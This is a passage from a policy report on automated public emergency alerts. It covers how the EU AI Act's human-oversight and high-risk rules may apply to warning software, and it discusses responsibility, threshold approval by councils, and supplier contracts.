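The rows also affect each other. If software sends the first flood alert with simple advice, such as moving to higher ground and staying out of the water, an operator needs to follow it quickly with details about roads. If an agency automates the first alert and then removes the operator, it also automates the evacuation advice, probably without meaning to.

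### What European law requires

Agencies in the European Union also need to know whether the law lets them divide decisions this way. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but public warning software may not count as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and that rule has exceptions.

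The Act's oversight duties don't require a person to approve each warning before it is issued. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so supervision after issue would probably be enough for an earthquake alert. Two of the duties are hard to apply to warnings. The duty to allow reversal would in practice have to mean a fast correction, because nobody can reverse an alert that people have already read. The Act also says that stopping a system should leave it in a "safe state", but a stopped warning system is safe only if somebody else is ready to warn the public.

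*Annex III* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists as high-risk software that classifies emergency calls or dispatches police, firefighters and ambulances. It also lists safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not mention public warnings.

Examples from the European Commission's draft guidelines support a narrow reading. The Commission's *Essential Services* page excludes software that monitors weather or seismic activity for signs of disaster, because such software has no link to dispatching emergency services. A wildfire system that automatically sends firefighters, or clearly recommends how to deploy them, is high-risk. A tool that interprets flood or wildfire risk to help position crews in advance falls within the category but is exempt if analysts and the commander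 confirm its output.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page makes a similar distinction. It classes software as high-risk if it links water levels to the management of locks to protect road traffic in a flood, but not if it only warns a power grid's control room about a likely outage, because an operator decides what to do. On this reading, the law would require human oversight of a system that operates a lock but might not require it for one that told 100,000 people to leave their homes, which seems the wrong way round if the aim is to protect life.

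None of these examples covers software that sends a public alert, so some doubt remains. A flood system that alerted phones and also dispatched rescue boats would probably be high-risk because of the boats. The status of AI software that sounds sirens below a drinking-water reservoir is also uncertain. Under the July amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. The siren software might meet that definition, but a court could decide that it warns the public without being part of the water supply.

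The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) can't settle which systems are high-risk under the EU's AI Act. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's web page on the draft adds that the examples are not exhaustive and may change. The Commission took comments until 23 June 2026, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

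The July amendments gave agencies more time by moving the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*.

The amended Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems, whether or not those systems are labelled high-risk, to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the staff's training and the setting in which they work. This would apply to a weather service that uses AI to draft warnings, but the Act does not require the service to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A slide presentation might be enough to comply, but it would do very little to help a forecaster recognise a bad draft.

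Data protection law probably adds little. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Green describes as the best-known law against fully automated decisions, protects individuals from decisions about them, but a cell broadcast goes to every phone in range, whoever owns it. Many such laws also include a right to ask for a human review afterwards, which would come too late to help someone who had needed the alert.

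An agency not bound by Article 14 could still use it as a checklist. The duties to explain the system's limits, guard against overreliance and provide a way to stop the system are sensible for any software that can send an alert to a million phones.

### Who is responsible for an automatic alert

If software sends an alert without human approval, the operator on duty can't be responsible for the decision to send it. She is still responsible for what she can control, such as how quickly she cancels a false alert. Responsibility for the decision to send belongs to the people who chose the threshold, accepted the software and set the sensor maintenance budget.

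Investigations tend to start with whoever was closest to the mistake. Hawaii dismissed the officer who sent the missile alert, but other people had put test and real alerts in the same menu and left the checklist without steps for correcting a false alert. Green would start the scrutiny earlier by requiring an agency to justify its system in writing and win public approval before using it.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting and then accepts or rejects the proposal. A county could treat automatic sirens the same way. Councillors don't need to understand the hydrology to choose between a threshold that catches nine in ten floods with 20 false alerts and one that catches six in ten with five false alerts. They can judge better than an engineer how many false alerts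 their town will tolerate.

Public approval would also reduce the fear of blame that makes officials wait. An engineer who alone approves a low threshold may worry about every false alert that follows. If the council has voted for that threshold and published the expected number of false alerts, the engineer has less reason to fear blame for alerts within that number.

The main drawback is that public approval is slow. After a wildfire, bare slopes shed rain much faster, and a threshold that was right in May could be dangerously high in September. The council could let the emergency manager lower the threshold at once, then review the change at its next meeting.

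Suppliers also need clear duties, since an agency can't inspect every line of the software it buys. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. A warning agency could put similar terms in any contract, including a duty to report known faults and help investigate false alerts. The agency should also record the software version, threshold and sensor readings behind each alert. Without that record, the agency and its supplier can blame each other, and the operator may be blamed for their mistakes.
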